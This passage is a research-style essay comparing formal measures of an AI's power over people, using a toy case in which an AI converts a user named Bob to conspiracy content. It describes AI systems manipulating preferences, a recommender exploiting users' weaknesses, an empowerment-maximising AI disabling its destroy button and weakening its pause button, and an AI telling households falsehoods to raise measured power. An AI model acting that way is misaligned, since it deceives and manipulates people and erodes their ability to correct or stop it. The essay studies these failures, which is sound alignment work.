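Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest discounted total available under R, and $\mathcal{D}$ is an assumed distribution of reward functions. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step. Suppose the two outcomes open to Bob at the button, AI off and AI on, each have a value drawn at random between 0 and 1. Someone who can choose takes the better one, which averages 2/3, while someone stuck with one outcome averages 1/2. Natural and influenced Bob can both choose, so both have a POWER of 2/3. The figure depends on the assumed distribution. If the draws for the AI-off outcome fell between 0.8 and 1, a person with no other option would average 0.9, which illustrates the complaint that POWER can reward luck.

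Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, involves no goals at all. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions b and the states s′ that follow, meaning the most information that the choice of action can carry into the world:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(b)} \; \mathbb{I}(b;\, s')$$

Bob's two actions lead with certainty to two different outcomes, so he has one bit of empowerment in either state.

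Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead measure how many goals a person could attain. A goal g is any set of states that the person might want the world to be in. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure mostly from axioms, for example that an unreachable goal adds nothing and that the power from independent choices adds up:

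$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

$C^g(s)$ is the discounted probability that the person would reach g if they had that goal, given how the AI behaves and how well people act on their goals. Raising it to an exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable results, and the suggested value is 2. A choice between two certain outcomes then scores log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results at probability ½ each, scores log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits, though its empowerment is still one bit. Ignoring discounting, Bob can reach either outcome with certainty, so natural and influenced Bob again have one bit each.

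In both papers the AI neither knows nor estimates anyone's actual goals, because goals change and behaviour does not reliably identify them. The measure therefore fully counts influenced Bob's ability to press a button he will never want to press. If the AI never did anything, Bob could not get conspiracy content whatever he pressed, so he would have one attainable goal and log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power. By this measure, an AI that converts him and leaves him the button gives him more power than an AI that does nothing.

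The last definition avoids choosing a judge by requiring agreement. The AI has power over someone if it has a policy π that every reachable self considers worse than inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) < EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Conversion does not count as harm under this definition, because natural Bob loses 1,100 by it but influenced Bob gains 2,000. ParetoUD let every possible self veto the AI's policy, whereas this definition lets every possible self, including the one the AI would create, veto a claim of harm. Suppose the AI could also charge a fee that both Bobs score at −5 a step. Charging the fee and otherwise leaving Bob alone counts as harm, because both selves score it as a loss of 50. Charging it while converting him does not, because influenced Bob still gains 1,950. Under this definition, an AI could take Bob's money without harming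 him as long as it also converted him.

| Definition | AI waits a step | AI starts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the distribution of θ | 0 | 1 |
| Loss by initial preferences | 0 | 1,100 |
| POWER at the button | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Empowerment at the button | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Heitzig and Potham's power at the button | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Loss that every self agrees on | None | None |

### Power that nobody uses

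An AI that could convert Bob but chooses to wait still has power over him in the ordinary sense. Lukes's original definition covered only the exercise of power, and he later called this a mistake, since power is a capacity that its holder may never use.

Reach is a capacity because it takes the maximum over everything the AI could do, so it stays at 1 even if the AI always waits. Loss by initial preferences can also be made a capacity by taking the largest loss that any policy could cause, which is 1,100 for natural Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the interaction begins, inaction scores −1,000 by his initial preferences and nothing the AI can do scores lower, so the largest possible loss is zero. By this definition, the AI has no power over him, even though it could keep him in that state permanently. But its reach would be 1, because he would recover without the AI.

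How much an AI can do to someone also depends on what it knows. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates recommenders that pick one video a day from 1,000 and try to get a user with fixed preferences to watch it to the end. A recommender that starts out knowing nothing about the user succeeds less than 40% of the time at first. One that knows both what the user enjoys and which tricks work on them, such as cliffhangers, succeeds about 77% of the time, and its users are worse off than if they had done something else. Both recommenders choose from videos generated in the same way, so listing their available actions would not distinguish them. The maximum in the definition of reach also misses this difference, because it includes policies that the AI has no means of discovering. It is an upper limit on what the AI can do now,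 though perhaps a fair estimate of what it could do after enough training.

The options measures describe the person's capacity and reflect the AI's capacity only indirectly. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, $C^g$ depends on how the AI actually behaves. If an AI granted every request but could stop at any moment, its user would have a lot of power by this measure, though Pettit would compare the user to the prisoner with the friendly guard. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring what a person with fixed goals can guarantee even when given the worst advice.

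Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version partly addresses the same worry. It models people as planning for the worst action the AI has not ruled out, which gives the AI a reason to make binding commitments, but it still calculates people's power from what the AI actually does. The later paper suggests making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even minimising human power. The AI would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it.

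### Teaching

A French tutor whose pupils all end up loving poetry has a reach of 1, just like Bob's AI. Dahl would probably have accepted this, since his own example of power is a teacher getting a student to read a book. A recommender that reliably turned tea drinkers into coffee drinkers would also have a reach of 1, because total variation ignores how much a change matters. Dahl doubted that any single number could fix this. He could get ten students to take an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He saw no way to tell whether he or the police had more power, because no valid scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability.

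Diana has the same scores as Bob, so an AI trainer that nudges her from the start leaves her 1,100 worse off by her initial preferences. Her energised self does not count this as a loss, so her two selves do not agree that she is worse off. Both definitions therefore give the same result for her as for Bob.

The options measures do somewhat better, because teaching often gives people new abilities. Suppose someone can reliably find and enjoy one kind of poem, and after a year of French can choose between two. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, they have gained one bit, whichever kind they prefer. Conspiracy videos give Bob no comparable ability. But these measures only detect new skills, and teaching can change tastes alone, while manipulation can come with new skills. A drama teacher who gets a pupil to love plays she could always have gone to see adds nothing to the pupil's options, whereas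 a cult that taught its recruits Sanskrit would add to theirs.

### Contented people with and without buttons

Suppose the AI starts at once and then disables the button. Influenced Bob does not mind, since he was never going to press it. His sequence of cognitive states is the same as before, the loss by his initial preferences is still 1,100, and his selves still disagree about whether he has lost anything. Only the options measures change. His POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the other two measures fall from one bit to zero. These drops are consistent with Berlin's point that a person does not become free by losing the wish to leave. But the options measures do not capture the earlier stage, when the AI had removed Bob's wish to press the button and the button still worked.

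Suppose influenced Bob sometimes wishes he could stop watching, but watches so compulsively that he would then press the button only one time in ten. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the probability of reaching the AI-off outcome is now 0.1, and his power is log₂(1 + 0.01), or about 0.01 bits, even though the button works. Empowerment would still be one bit, because it depends on which actions are available and not on how well people carry out their intentions. The formula can thus distinguish an addict, who wants to stop but can't and has lost nearly all his power, from a convert, who has no wish to stop and has lost none.

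Giving more weight to the goals people actually have can give the AI a reason to change them. Heitzig and Potham mention such weighting as a natural extension, in which the AI gradually learns people's goals and the formula weights each goal by its current probability. The weights would then depend on preferences that the AI can change. Suppose the button works only half the time. Natural Bob wants the AI off and has a probability of 0.5 of getting his way, so his weighted power is log₂(0.5²) = −2 bits. Influenced Bob wants it on and is certain to get his way, so his is log₂ 1 = 0. An AI that maximised weighted power would therefore gain two bits by changing what Bob wants. Real-time reward creates the same incentive. Ignoring people's actual goals avoids this problem, but leaves the AI no way to notice that those goals have changed.

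### An AI that maximises people's power

Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems should pursue their measure, added up over people and time in a way that favours those with the least power. They advise against fully maximising it, in case it leaves something out. Such an AI would have no direct reason to convert Bob, since his actual goals do not enter the formula, but it would also have no reason to avoid converting him as a side effect of something useful. In this respect it resembles an agent with a path-specific objective.

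The AI would probably leave the person a pause button. In one result, the AI can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives. It enables the pause button unless it expects people to press either button too often, or unless a pause would reduce their power too much while it lasted. The last condition is worrying because the more someone's options come to depend on the AI, the more power they lose during a pause, and the weaker the AI's reason to let them pause it.

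Such an AI may also have a reason to change how reliably people act on their goals. Heitzig and Potham model this reliability with a rationality parameter β, the same kind of parameter that governed choices in the simulated recommender of 2022. They allow β to vary from state to state, which they point out gives the AI an incentive to bring about states where it is high. They have in mind better human thinking, but people can also become more decisive by becoming narrower. At the button, Bob would pick the action that serves his goal with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+1)$. If β is 1 for natural Bob and 4 for influenced Bob, these probabilities are 0.73 and 0.98, and the formula gives natural Bob about 0.10 bits of power and influenced Bob about 0.95. Converting him would therefore count as a large gain in his power. The 2022 recommender steered users this way to get engagement, but this AI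 would do it to empower them.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a related problem with beliefs. Their AI might mislead people about how others will behave when the truth would leave everyone able to achieve less. They expect this in coordination problems and social dilemmas, where people acting on accurate expectations of one another end up far from the outcome that would be best for all. Suppose the households in a town will save water during a drought only if they think everyone else is saving it, but a third of them are not. If the AI falsely tells them that everyone is, the reservoir lasts longer and most households can do more of whatever they might want to do, so their measured power goes up.

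The paper suggests a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and the AI's own model of that behaviour. This would discourage such lies and encourage the AI to share what it knows. The penalty would not cover false beliefs about other matters, such as Bob's conspiracies, or changes in what people want. The researchers are also unsure whether the deception is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases human power as they measure it. That defence depends on their measure of power. Lukes would have regarded control over people's beliefs as a prime example of power over them, whatever its effect on their options.

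### Recent work on disempowerment

Like Oberman's, other recent definitions either stop short of changing goals or assume that something in the person stays fixed. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures how much control a bystander loses when an AI assistant helps somebody else. In preliminary experiments on 110 generated layouts, rewarding the assistant for the combined empowerment of user and bystander greatly reduced the bystander's loss but also lowered the user's reward. The paper leaves open how bystanders adapt to being disempowered repeatedly. They might find ways around the assistant or give up. Measuring empowerment alone would not reveal that they had given up, because empowerment does not depend on what people try to do.

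Sharma and colleagues come closer to settling Bob's case by testing whether people see their situation accurately and act on their values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing likes. If the conspiracy content has left Bob with false beliefs, he is disempowered, even if he enjoys it and his button works well. Diana is not disempowered if she understands what her trainer is doing and has always valued her health. This definition matches most people's reactions to the two stories more closely than the others considered here.

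It does this by relying on values that stay fixed while preferences change. One of the paper's own examples shows how that could fail. In a discussion, an AI assistant may press someone, without their realising it, into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection, or the opposite. Their actions may then no longer fit their values. But if the conversations continue for years and never include a false statement, the opinion could become one of the person's values. Their actions would fit their values again, and a check at that point that covered only accuracy and fit would find no disempowerment.
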